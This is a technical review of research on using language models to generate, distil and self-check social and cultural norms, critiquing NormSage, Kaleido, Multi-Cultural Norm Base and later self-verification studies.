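The explanation fits the Moral Integrity Corpus generator less well. That generator was trained on exchanges between a user and a chatbot, so it should have transferred better than the one trained on Reddit titles, but it did worse on every quality. Each exchange is one question and one reply, often a bizarre one, and may be no closer to family life than a post title is. A poor choice of architecture or decoding method could also account for much of the 2.2, since the relevance of Ziems and colleagues' own generators varied widely with both.

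### What the frame supplied

Fung and colleagues added frames because GPT-3's first attempts often weren't well-formed norms. They define a well-formed norm as a self-contained sentence that combines an action or custom with a judgment of how acceptable or common it is. "Deliver the best results" fails because it is only an instruction. This definition is broader than Social-Chem-101's definition of a rule of thumb because it includes purely descriptive norms, such as a statement that a custom is common.

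Without a frame or cultural labels, NormSage scored 2.8 for well-formedness, while the GPT-2 XL trained on Social-Chem-101 scored 3.9. With both, NormSage scored 4.5. Plain GPT-3 also scored 2.8, so the filters had no effect on form. GPT-3 may have already learned the norms, but it didn't express them in the form the researchers wanted until they specified it.

A trained generator learns the form of a norm from its corpus. The prompt saved work by replacing thousands of examples with a short template. It also let the prompt's author choose that form, which the crowdworkers' instructions had set before. For instance, a template that begins with the name of a culture will produce claims about cultures, whether or not the speakers' culture affects their behaviour.

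Human-written data doesn't guarantee good form either. The rules retrieved from the Moral Integrity Corpus were all written by people, but they scored only 3.1 for well-formedness. Raters may have marked irrelevant rules down on every scale, even though a rule's form shouldn't depend on the dialogue it appears beside. They may also have rated tidy sentences higher in every respect. That would inflate the frame's apparent benefit, because relevance, insight and relatableness all rose along with form when the researchers added structure. The cultural labels may also have given GPT-3 useful information about the speakers. Fung and colleagues report frames and labels as one condition, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

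### Method, size and data

The headline result, 70.4% against zero, favors prompting over training on norms, but it can't establish that prompting is better because the systems compared differed in too many other ways.

One difference is that GPT-3 is far larger than the GPT-2 XL generator. T0pp, with about 11 billion parameters, partly tests whether prompting alone is enough, since it was also prompted and its developers had trained it to respond to prompts. It never produced a best norm, and it came last on every quality except relevance. So prompting doesn't help when the model is too weak for the task. The experiment didn't include a model of GPT-3's size trained on a norm corpus, so it can't show whether GPT-3 won because of the prompt or because it was by far the largest model tested.

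The training data is another difference. Neither generator was trained on norms written for scenes between people, so the test measured how well they transferred to unfamiliar material. NormSage-mini, a GPT-2 XL trained on norms drawn from conversations, did better than the GPT-2 XL trained on Social-Chem-101, which is direct evidence that the training data mattered. GPT-3 is the better choice for a developer who wants norms for television dialogue and has only Reddit titles to train on, but the result doesn't show which approach is better for a developer who has a corpus from the right setting.

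NormSage also had help that the baselines lacked. Its filters discarded weak candidates, and Fung and colleagues could have applied the same filters to the generators' rules. It was also designed to use background summaries, which the generators had never been trained to do. GPT-3's training data may have included discussion of some of the shows, since people had been writing about *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory* online for years before it was trained. That would help it interpret five lines out of context, but it wouldn't help with a private conversation.

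The claim that prompting finds norms that a corpus lacks is still untested. None of the five scales measures novelty. The closest is insightfulness, on which the version without structure scored 3.5 and rules copied from Social-Chem-101 scored 3.8. A direct test would search the corpus for each NormSage norm and count those with no counterpart.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that by 2022 a developer with no norm data for a setting could get better norms from a large model with a careful prompt and some filtering than from generators trained on the two corpora then available.

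### Speed and cost in 2022

NormSage took 8.6 seconds to find the norms in a dialogue and 3.8 seconds to check a conversation against norms. According to Fung and colleagues, this is over ten times faster than human annotation. If a dialogue here means one five-line chunk, their collection contains about 28,000 dialogues, and extracting norms from all of them one request at a time would take just under three days. These timings are for GPT-3 as a service in 2022 and don't indicate how long a current model would take.

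People still had to judge the results. Fung and colleagues paid raters $15 an hour, and the earlier version of their paper gives a price of $0.34 per task. If ten raters judged each of 100 dialogues, with a separate task for each of the five qualities, the ratings would have cost around $1,700. Rating tens of thousands of norms this way would be too expensive, and most of the norms in NormsKB were checked only by GPT-3, which had also generated them.

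### What later researchers kept

Later work also prompts models to find norms, usually with more human involvement or more data. *MINDS* (2025), which presents a cross-cultural corpus of dialogues, shares Fung and colleagues' objection to static collections of norms and credits NormSage with making discovery dynamic. But it criticizes NormSage for not labeling which turns of a conversation follow or break a norm, which limits its use for tracking norms as people talk.

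*Hiding in Plain Sight* addresses that gap. Its framework also discovers norms from dialogues instead of starting from a fixed list, and it produces NormHint, a dataset with turn-level labels for violations. Fine-tuning a model on the violation data made it better at recognising possible violations. The discovery process therefore supplied the kind of training data that Fung and colleagues had hoped to do without.

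To obtain Korean norms, *NormGenesis* (2025) supplements a large model's implicit knowledge by prompting it with South Korean responses from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. It adapts its English and Chinese norms from an existing set. Native speakers or cultural experts then validate every norm, which is feasible because there are only 120 per language, ten in each of twelve categories.

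A large model can also work in the opposite direction, from a norm to a scene. One prompt in *NORMCRAFT* gives Claude Sonnet a norm and asks for a scene in which someone follows it, breaks it or has yet to act. The prompt forbids the model to state the scene's moral. Because the prompt supplies the norm, this use doesn't depend on the model having learned the right norms.

The prompts in *Reading the Room* (2026) are closest to the original idea. They show a model sample conversations and ask it to summarise the normative criteria in one or two sentences. They can also include the model's earlier guesses, so that it revises them as it sees more conversations. A further prompt has the model edit a draft reply to fit the criteria. NormSage gave GPT-3 five lines at a time, so most of what GPT-3 claimed about a society had to come from the model itself. A model that reads several conversations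 from one group is more likely to pick up a norm it hadn't already learned.

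## The case for training a small model on a large model's norms

Crowdworkers who build a norm corpus decide what the norms are and write the examples that a small model learns from. Advocates of distillation give both jobs to a large model and keep the small trained model as the generator. The developer then pays for the large model only while building the dataset, and afterwards has the weights of a generator that is cheap to run.

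Generating norms with a large model can cost much less than paying crowdworkers to write them. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-4 wrote 218,000 values, rights and duties for $1,043.80, or about half a cent each. They judged that crowdworkers would have cost too much for a dataset of that size. In an informal comparison, their own lists of moral considerations were more accurate than GPT-4's, but GPT-4's were often broader.

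### How a student can improve on its teacher

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. In the classic form, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Providers of proprietary models rarely reveal those probabilities in full, so norm researchers use the teacher's text instead. The teacher generates norms, a filter discards some of them, and the student trains on the remaining ones as it would on norms written by crowdworkers.

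Write $q(r \mid s)$ for the probability that the teacher writes norm $r$ for situation $s$, and let $a(s, r)$ be 1 if the filter keeps the norm and 0 if it doesn't. With enough data and capacity, the student approaches

$$p_\theta(r \mid s) \approx \frac{q(r \mid s)\, a(s, r)}{\sum_{r'} q(r' \mid s)\, a(s, r')}.$$

The small model (the student) learns from norms that the large model (the teacher) generates and a filter accepts. Its training distribution is the teacher's distribution with the rejected norms removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. If 70% of the teacher's norms are good, and the filter keeps 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, it keeps 63 good norms and 9 bad ones out of every 100. The student's training set is then 87.5% good.

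A filter can't add norms that the teacher model never generates. Filtering also can't explain why a student model would outperform a teacher whose output has gone through the same filter. That comparison matters because a developer could filter the teacher's output and skip training a student.

### NormSage-mini

Fung and colleagues wanted an open alternative to a pipeline that depends on GPT-3, so they trained NormSage-mini, a GPT-2 XL model, on NormSage's output. Raters scored it in the same test as the full system.

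| Quality | NormSage-mini | GPT-2 XL trained on Social-Chem-101 | GPT-3, plain prompt | Full NormSage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Well-formedness | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Correctness | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Insightfulness | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Relatableness | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Judged best (%) | 11.9 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 70.4 |

NormSage-mini scored higher than plain GPT-3 on all five qualities, although GPT-3 is far larger and generated NormSage-mini's training data. Filtering probably explains part of the difference. The prompt explains another part, because a student model trained on norms in a fixed frame learns that frame. Unframed NormSage output scored poorly for form, so NormSage-mini's form score of 4.2 suggests that it learned mostly from framed norms. Even so, raters picked plain GPT-3's norms as the best about twice as often as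 NormSage-mini's.

The student model, GPT-2 XL, scored only 0.3 points lower than the full system for form, but 0.9 lower for correctness. It could learn the form of a norm from examples, but not everything GPT-3 had learned about how people live. Fung and colleagues write that the student performs "competitively", which overstates its results, since raters judged it best in 11.9% of cases and its teacher best in 70.4%.

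The Social-Chem-101 column is the relevant one for choosing between human and machine authors, because both models there are GPT-2 XL. The model trained on NormSage's norms did better on four qualities and tied on the fifth. But its training norms came from dialogue, like the test, and its biggest lead was in relevance, where that match should show. A model trained on human-written norms for television dialogue might have done just as well. Copying the closest human-written rule from Social-Chem-101 still beat the NormSage-trained model on correctness (3.9) and insight (3.8).

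### Values, rights and duties from GPT-4

Sorensen and colleagues tried distillation with a better teacher and far more careful selection. Their situations came from text that people had typed into Delphi's public demo. They started with 1.3 million entries, had a language model remove those that described no action or had no moral relevance, and kept 31,000. One of these is "Going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a hospital".

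GPT-4 generated the ValuePrism dataset from prompts asking for every value, right and duty that people might bring to a situation, including ones that conflict. A value is a good that people pursue, such as honesty. A right is a claim that someone has against others, and a duty is an obligation. GPT-4 also explained each item briefly and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it or possibly either. For example, the safety of other road users opposes speeding to get one's wife to the hospital, and her right to healthcare supports it. The dataset has about seven items per situation.

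Only some of these items resemble social norms. A duty to respect other people's property is nearly a rule of thumb, but "honesty" becomes one only when the model adds that honesty opposes telling a lie. The results therefore apply to norm generation by analogy.

The student models, called Kaleido, range from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The main one has 3 billion and trained for 19 hours on two A100 graphics processors. Each model was trained to generate an item for a situation, explain it, classify whether it supports the action and score its relevance. The relevance labels were assigned automatically, with items GPT-4 had written for that situation as the relevant examples and items it had written for other situations as the irrelevant ones. As Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, the relevance score therefore comes closer to predicting what GPT-4 would generate than what people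 find relevant. It correlates only weakly with the share of people who call an item relevant (0.25 to 0.31), and the correlation doesn't rise steadily with model size.

To produce a list, Kaleido generates 100 candidates with beam search. It scores each for relevance, sorts them from highest to lowest and drops those below a threshold. It then works down the list and skips any item that shares too many words with an item already kept, or is too similar in meaning to one. Sorensen and colleagues set the thresholds to make the lists as similar as possible to GPT-4's, as measured by ROUGE.

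Raters then compared Kaleido's list with GPT-4's for 200 situations that the student models had not trained on, with two raters per situation. The raters saw the items without explanations. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won against GPT-4.

| Model | Overall (%) | Coverage (%) | Accuracy (%) | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido 11B | 58.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 | 8.3 |
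| Kaleido 3B | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 8.2 |
| Kaleido 770M | 57.9 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 8.2 |
| Kaleido 220M | 44.9 | 59.0 | 50.8 | 8.1 |
| Kaleido 60M | 32.0 | 53.0 | 37.1 | 8.5 |
| Kaleido 3B, longer lists | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 | 11.1 |
| Kaleido 3B, shorter lists | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 | 5.0 |
| Kaleido 3B, no relevance step | 51.9 | 81.4 | 64.3 | 11.2 |
| Kaleido 3B, no duplicate removal | 50.0 | 60.5 | 52.9 | 8.2 |
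| 3B model writing its list in one pass | 42.5 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.5 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4 (by definition) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 7.0 |

The three largest students beat their teacher on every measure. With 400 judgments per model, sampling error is roughly plus or minus five points, so the order among those three means little and the 3B model's overall lead is borderline. The drop below 770 million parameters is much too large to be noise. Raters also disagreed a lot. On accuracy, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.05.

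### Do raters just like longer lists?

Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred longer outputs, and Kaleido's lists are longer than GPT-4's, so length may have helped Kaleido in the comparison. When they shortened the 3B model's lists by changing its thresholds, its win rate for accuracy fell from 58.9% to 32.4%. With the longest lists, it rose to 69.0%. If the relevance score works, stricter thresholds should remove the most doubtful items first and leave a more accurate list. Raters therefore seem to have given credit for length even when asked about accuracy.

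List length does not fully explain the results, though. The 60M model wrote longer lists than any other size at the standard settings and lost badly. GPT-3.5 wrote eight items per list and also lost. Without the relevance step, the 3B model averaged 11.2 items and won 51.9% of comparisons, while lists of almost the same length that had gone through that step won 58.0%.

No test compares GPT-4 with Kaleido lists cut to the same length. Linear interpolation between the results for the shorter and standard versions of the 3B model suggests roughly how it would do. At GPT-4's length of 7.0 items, it would win about 49% of comparisons overall, 51% on coverage and 49% on accuracy. Kaleido therefore probably ties with GPT-4, its teacher, at equal length.

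The 11B model fits on one or two graphics processors, yet it also did about as well as GPT-4 on two other ratings, which list length does not affect. Raters accepted 94.8% of its explanations and 94.7% of GPT-4's. They accepted 92.6% of its labels for support or opposition and 93.1% of GPT-4's.

The 3B Kaleido tied with GPT-4 because it generates many candidates and then selects among them. A model with the same size and training data that wrote its list in one pass lost to GPT-4 when their lists were nearly equal in length. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the relevance score acts as a critic of the small model's own output, and that a model of this size can become a strong specialist with enough examples. The comparison doesn't include a system that asks GPT-4 for 100 candidates and filters them. Such a system might well have won.

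Kaleido did much worse at predicting what particular people had said. To get a verdict on an action $a$, Sorensen and colleagues add up the labels of the items $v$ on its list, weighting each by relevance:

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a).$$

Here $R$ is the relevance score and $V(v \mid a)$ measures how far the item supports or opposes the action. On the Social-Chem-101 part of the Commonsense Norm Bank, this method was right 48.2% of the time. Always giving the most common label gets 46.7%, and Delphi, which had trained on the workers' judgments, gets 78.0%. A simple statistical correction fitted to the workers' labels raised Kaleido's accuracy to 63.0%. About half the gap to Delphi therefore came from how the workers used the labels, which supports the suspicion that unfamiliar labelling also held GPT-4 back on this data. The other half remained, so GPT-4's broad lists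 of what people might care about didn't replace data on these workers' actual judgments.

### Norms without any source text

Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, argue that NormSage needs real dialogue, which isn't available for every culture and covers only some settings. They instead prompted ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) with only a description of a conversation, called a frame. Each frame sets ten factors, including the culture, the topic, the place, the speakers' ages, how close they are and who has more power. Another factor is whether the conversation involves a greeting, request, apology, persuasion or criticism. For example, a frame might specify an apology from an employee to an older boss in a Chinese restaurant.

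The listed values allow more than 60 million combinations, many of them absurd, such as a student and a professor making small talk in a police station. To remove these, Pham and colleagues wrote 30 rules by hand and trained a classifier on about 41,000 frames, of which people labelled about 6,400 and ChatGPT labelled the rest.

ChatGPT then wrote norms from the surviving frames, using sentence templates that name a culture, an action and a situation. A program removed near-duplicates within each culture, and ChatGPT filtered out norms it classified as incorrect. The final dataset has 155,929 norms from 28,804 frames, covering American, British, Canadian, Indian, Afghan and Chinese culture. ChatGPT often left out some of the factors in the frame, so many of the norms are too general.

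To see whether their norms were useful training data, Pham and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on those norms and on two human-written datasets, Social-Chem-101 and NormBank. In NormBank, people labelled behaviours as expected, okay or unexpected under stated conditions. The three tests were writing a rule for a conversation in the Moral Integrity Corpus, judging whether a piece of etiquette from the EtiCor collection is acceptable in a given region of the world, and predicting NormBank's labels. The last two tests use the F1 score, which combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.

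| Training data for Llama 3 | Author of the norms | Moral Integrity Corpus (ROUGE-L) | EtiCor (F1) | NormBank (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 14.7 | 72.5 | 9.7 |
| Multi-Cultural Norm Base | ChatGPT | 29.5 | 81.0 | 30.8 |
| Social-Chem-101 | People | 19.5 | – | – |
| NormBank | People | – | 70.7 | 45.3 |

The ChatGPT-written norms beat the human-written ones in the first two tests. Pham and colleagues conclude that their dataset generalises well across domains and cultures. The EtiCor result is the best evidence for this, since neither dataset came from EtiCor. The student trained on the ChatGPT-written norms scored 8.5 points higher than plain Llama 3, while training on NormBank lowered the score slightly. When the norms were retrieved instead, adding the closest ChatGPT-written norm to the prompt raised the score to 75.3, and adding a NormBank entry lowered it to 68.9.

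The format of the training data may account for part of this. Pham and colleagues turned some of their norms into negative ones so that their student model would learn to tell acceptable statements from unacceptable ones, which is the EtiCor task. NormBank instead trains a model to sort behaviours into three classes under a list of conditions.

The rule-writing test is weaker evidence because it measured only similarity to the human references, and nobody rated the rules' relevance. The student's rules averaged 9.1 words, close to the references' 8.7, while the Social-Chem model's averaged 11. Rules picked at random from this corpus scored 26.2 under Ziems and colleagues' more generous scoring, so a score of 29.5 is little evidence that a rule fits its conversation.

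On NormBank's own labels, training on the human-written data clearly worked better than training on ChatGPT's norms, as you would expect when the training and test items come from the same dataset. ChatGPT's norms raised Llama 3's score from 9.7 to 30.8, a gain that looks large only because the untrained model did so badly. Guessing among three equally common labels would score about 33, so 30.8 isn't good evidence that the student knew the norms. The score of 9.7 suggests that the untrained model misused the labels.

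### What the student inherits

A small model trained on a large model's norms learns the large model's mistakes as readily as its good norms. Crowdworkers also make mistakes, but they make different ones, so a model trained on all their norms can average out much of the error. A single large model may repeat the same mistake in thousands of examples, and the small model then learns it as a rule. Norms that the large model omits are a worse problem, because nothing in the training data shows that they are missing.

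Kaleido's output has errors that could have come from either the teacher or the student. Among ten randomly chosen examples from the 3B version, one lists compassion as a reason to high-five someone because their dog has died. Another counts the duty to follow traffic laws against driving at the maximum speed of the road, although driving at the limit is legal. To check for contrived reasons, Sorensen and colleagues wrote ten clearly bad actions, such as genocide, and ten clearly good ones. Kaleido gave no reasons in favour of the bad actions or against the good ones. That rules out the most alarming failures, but the high-five example shows that milder ones still occur.

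They also did more to validate the teacher's data than anyone else here. Three crowdworkers reviewed each item for a tenth of the situations. This cost $4,680, over four times the cost of generating the whole dataset with GPT-4. All three rated the item good in 91% of cases, but the instructions were lenient. Workers were to accept an item they disagreed with if someone else could find it reasonable.

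The 91% figure also doesn't show how little the workers agreed about which items were bad. Individually, they accepted 97% of items. Three people who each rejected 3% at random would also all accept about 91% of items ($0.97^3 \approx 0.91$). Kappa was 0.04, which Sorensen and colleagues attribute to nearly all the answers being positive. That does depress kappa. Whatever the cause, the review shows that few items struck anyone as bad, but not which ones are bad.

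The workers could also tick a box and write in anything missing from a list, and they did so 0.35% of the time. When a second study directly asked about 600 Americans from varied backgrounds whether any perspective was missing, they said yes 30% of the time. Many of them wrote only "yes" or gave an answer that didn't fit the categories, so 30% overestimates the real omissions. But 0.35% is surely too low, since leaving a box empty is much easier than thinking of a consideration that GPT-4 has missed.

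People in the second study also said whether they personally agreed with each item, and they did 81% of the time. This is the closest any of the three projects comes to measuring whether people agree with what the teacher wrote. Agreement varied widely between items, and only 8% accepted that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord.

Sorensen and colleagues tested for omissions in another way, by checking their dataset for the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They found matches for all but one of the 41. The missing right was protection from interference with privacy, although "right to privacy" appears in their printed examples from the dataset. A checklist like this is useful because it doesn't depend on a rater's imagination. But the method can't be extended very far, because no comparable list exists for everyday norms, such as those about blenders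 and borrowed money.

The validation of Multi-Cultural Norm Base is much less extensive. Pham and colleagues had native workers rate 200 norms per culture, under 1% of the total. Average correctness was 3.8 out of 5, and British norms scored lowest, at 3.2, although Britain has more norms in the dataset than any other culture. The paper says in one place that each culture had a single annotator and in another that five workers scored each norm. It also reports agreement between raters, which requires more than one. If there was only one British rater, the low score might reflect a strict rater rather than bad norms. The ratings also don't measure whether norms are missing, because each worker saw one norm at a time.

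For NormSage-mini, Fung and colleagues had people rate the student's norms directly. Those ratings reflect both inherited and new errors without distinguishing between them. The full NormSage system scored 4.6 for correctness on the same dialogues, so most of the student's shortfall was probably not inherited.

### Giving the teacher the norm in advance

In some newer work, a large model writes the training examples but does not choose the norms. Zhang and colleagues used Claude this way, and *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for robots and other agents that act on what they see. The researchers trained NormPredictor, a 2-billion-parameter model, on generated images paired with short descriptions of the visible evidence and the applicable norm. A larger model wrote the descriptions, but the researchers gave it the rule, and people screened the results.

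Zhao and colleagues tested NormPredictor on 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can reach its goal either politely or rudely, for example by waiting in a queue or pushing past it. NormPredictor named the right norm in 67.3% of them. Gemini 3 Pro, which planned the agent's actions, followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes without help and in 50.2% when given NormPredictor's description. It followed the norm in 24.5% of scenes when given five general norms retrieved from NormBank instead, and in 70.4% when given the exact rule.

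A very small student improved the behaviour of a far larger model, which had apparently learned the norms but often failed to recognise when one applied. However, the test scenes cover only eleven types of task, each built around one norm, so the student needs to recognise familiar kinds of situation more than to produce new rules. This approach avoids norms that the teacher invented, but somebody still has to supply the norms, even if a few hundred were enough for Zhang and colleagues.

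## Whether a model can check its own norms

A prompted model is not fine-tuned on a corpus of human-written rules, so nothing outside the model confirms its norms. A sentence such as "it is polite to refuse a gift three times" may describe a custom of the culture in question, a custom from somewhere else or no real custom at all, and it reads equally well in each case.

Fung and colleagues have GPT-3 review its own candidate norms, because norms are subjective and language models sometimes make things up. This check only helps if the model's errors in judging norms differ from its errors in writing them. Otherwise, a gap in GPT-3's training text could lead it to write a false norm and then approve it.

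### How the two checks work

The correctness check shows GPT-3 one candidate norm, without the conversation it came from, and asks, "Is this a correct/acceptable social norm?" GPT-3 has to answer yes or no and then explain. NormSage turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

$$C = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

It drops any norm that scores below 0.7. For example, suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.48 and "no" has 0.12, with the rest spread over other words. The score is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8, so it keeps the norm. If "yes" has 0.36 and "no" has 0.24, the score is 0.6 and it drops the norm, even though "yes" is the more likely answer. The explanation can't affect the score because GPT-3 writes it after the verdict.

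The grounding check asks whether the conversation entails the norm, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. In practice, "entails" means that somebody follows the norm and "contradicts" means that somebody breaks it. Both make the norm relevant, so NormSage adds them together:

$$G = \frac{p(\text{entails}) + p(\text{contradicts})}{p(\text{entails}) + p(\text{contradicts}) + p(\text{irrelevant})}$$

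The threshold here is 0.6. Again with invented numbers, probabilities of 0.10 for "entails", 0.50 for "contradicts" and 0.20 for "irrelevant" give a score of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, so the norm is kept. With probabilities of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.50, the score is about 0.38 and the norm is discarded.

This second threshold is more lenient than it looks. A model with no basis for choosing among the labels would give each a third of the probability, and the norm would pass with a score of 0.67. On the correctness check, such a model would give the norm 0.5, which fails. Fung and colleagues describe both thresholds as tunable, so a developer who sees too many ungrounded norms can raise the grounding threshold.

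### What the checks added

The version of NormSage without frames or cultural labels adds only two checks to plain GPT-3. Raters judged plain GPT-3's norms best for 25.5% of dialogues and the checked norms best for 51.3%. The checked norms also scored higher for relevance and insightfulness, but not for form or relatableness, which neither check covers.

That is a large gain from two short prompts. Fung and colleagues tested the checks only together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed, though the grounding check probably accounts for some of the rise in relevance. Raters compared sets of norms, so removing one silly norm may have improved the rating of its whole set. The result shows that filtering helps, but not that GPT-3 is the right model to do it, because no other model or person filtered the same candidates.

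### GPT-3 as a judge of its own norms

A separate test compared how well GPT-3 and two other models could judge whether norms were correct. The other models were T0pp, the smaller prompted model from the main comparison, and a BART model that Fung and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict the agreement labels in Social-Chem-101. Crowdworkers labelled a random selection of GPT-3's norms as correct or incorrect. Fung and colleagues then built a test set of 50 correct and 50 incorrect norms, using only those on which at least three workers agreed.

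| Checker | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) | Explanations (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, checking its own norms | 81 | 85.3 | 4.2 |
| T0pp, prompted | 82 | 92.0 | 1.0 |
| BART, trained on agreement labels | 75 | 78.0 | – |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a checker gives a random correct norm a higher score than a random incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. T0pp wrote the least correct norms in the main comparison, yet it was better than GPT-3 at telling GPT-3's correct norms from its incorrect ones. Fung and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 tends to treat the content or wording of these norms as correct because it wrote them.

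The explanation is plausible, but this test can't establish it. The two models' accuracy differs by a single norm. With only 50 norms of each kind, the margin of error on each AUC is roughly six to nine points, so T0pp's lead could be chance. Even a real lead might only mean that T0pp is better at yes-or-no questions. To detect self-preference, researchers would need to have each model judge norms generated by both, then check whether it is unusually lenient towards its own.

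The trained classifier came last, which Fung and colleagues attribute to the lack of culture-specific rules in Social-Chem-101. The dataset's agreement labels may be another reason, since an American crowdworker can give a low score to a norm that is correct for a small community.

GPT-3's clear advantage was in explaining its verdicts. T0pp's explanations were circular and got the lowest possible rating. Good explanations help a person review the norms afterwards. But GPT-3 was wrong about 19 norms in 100, and a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict makes the mistake harder to spot.

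### Checking a norm against a conversation

To test grounding, Fung and colleagues paired dialogues with norms and labelled 100 pairs, split evenly between followed, broken and irrelevant norms. They scored each checker on distinguishing relevant norms from irrelevant ones and on distinguishing all three labels.

| Checker | Relevant or not: accuracy (%) | AUC (%) | Three labels: accuracy (%) | AUC (%) |
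|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 79 | 91.6 | 80 | 92.7 |
| T0pp | 67 | 94.2 | 29 | 34.1 |
| BART trained on GPT-3's verdicts | 69 | 75.3 | 59 | 53.8 |
| BART trained on dialogue inference | 67 | 70.1 | 33 | 44.9 |

About 67% of the norms were relevant, so a checker that always answered "relevant" would be right that often. GPT-3's 79% accuracy is therefore a modest result. T0pp's high AUC shows that it ranked the pairs well but used a poor cutoff between relevant and irrelevant. On the three-label task, GPT-3 was far ahead, and the models not trained on its verdicts did no better than chance.

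GPT-3 did so well on three labels partly because the prompt named a speaker. Without a name, its accuracy was 68%. In the *Citizen Khan* scene, Mr Khan breaks the norm of letting others speak while Dave follows it, so whether the norm is followed has no single answer unless the question names a speaker. Fung and colleagues report each checker's better result, with or without the name, which slightly inflates all the scores.

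Later systems require still more detail. *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Context Grounding of Conversations* (2024) has a model identify who acted, who was affected and how the norm was broken. Its correctness check is also narrower than NormSage's, because people help define the norm concepts and the model only has to judge whether a description fits one of them.

Newer models still make mistakes on this task. In *CCBENCH* (2026), which tests chatbots on culturally coded health questions, a model judged whether a character in a conversation follows or avoids a norm. It agreed with one annotator 78.8% of the time and with another 87.5%, while the annotators always agreed with each other.

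Raters gave GPT-3's grounding explanations 4.1 out of 5 and preferred them to human-written ones in around 40% of cases. The abstract describes them as matching human quality, which is generous unless many of the other comparisons were ties. It also gives an AUC of 94.6% for grounding, which Fung and colleagues kept in the published abstract. The preprint's detailed results give 91.6% for relevance and 92.7% for three labels, which are safer to quote.

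GPT-3 had an advantage in judging whether a norm fit the quoted lines, because the evidence was in the prompt. It could compare a norm about interrupting, for example, with those lines. To judge whether a norm was correct, it had only the norm itself and what it had learned in training.

### Do newer models favour their own mistakes?

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran the crossed experiment that NormSage lacks, though on questions about medical images. Six small open models each judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges in general accepted each error, the analysis found that every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a model that would accept half of another model's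 comparable errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

When the models answered the question again without seeing the wrong answer, they repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, 79% of the time, so they weren't just responding to familiar wording. If GPT-3's leniency also comes from faulty knowledge, rewording a norm before checking it won't help much, because the model will still have that knowledge.

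In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in text tasks. They studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks and measured what they call verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that were right before checking. For example, if 70% of a model's norms were good and 85% of the ones it accepted were good, the gain would be 15 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model of another family. The more similar two models' answers were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

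Even strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, possibly because they had already done so while writing them. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Lu and colleagues also found that the gains depended on the kind of task. They were largest in maths and logic, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, and smaller on questions of knowledge, because checking the answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. None of the nine benchmarks covers social norms, but whether Taiwanese families usually eat a heavy lunch is a question of knowledge. Self-checking therefore seems poorly suited to judging whether norms are correct.

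Some recent models check their own answers fairly well. In *PROVE* (2026), another study of medical images, GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 80.1% when judging its own answers, while the other models had about 64% to 65% on theirs. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found biases from –38% to +90%, so some models underrate their own work.

A model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, rather than out of self-preference, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores with independent "gold" judgments. A model may also miss its own mistakes because they are hard for anyone to see. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble finding errors in its own maths, but GPT-5 also did worst when checking Gemini's solutions.

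### Is a different checker better?

The results from Jin and colleagues and from Lu and colleagues support using a checker from another model family, but swapping models changes both whether the checker wrote the answers and how good it is at checking. In *PROVE*, the pooled AUC rose from 72.6% with self-checking to 82.1% when GPT-5.4 checked other models' answers. Part of that gain probably came from GPT-5.4 being a better checker, regardless of which model wrote the answers.

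*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared ten ways of reviewing a model's work. The best three used a second model, but the top one (F1 32.3%) was not significantly better than a method without one (28.6%). The choice of reviewer seemed to matter more, since a weaker second model scored only 24.0%, but that comparison is also too uncertain to be conclusive. A developer who replaces GPT-3 with an unrelated but worse model may get a worse filter.

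Another option is to keep the same model and improve the check. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can catch its own errors when the check narrows the task or supplies new information, for instance by comparing several rival answers or looking up a source for one claim. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that a simple correctness prompt produced useful training data for maths, and that separate checks for factuality, consistency and correctness did better.

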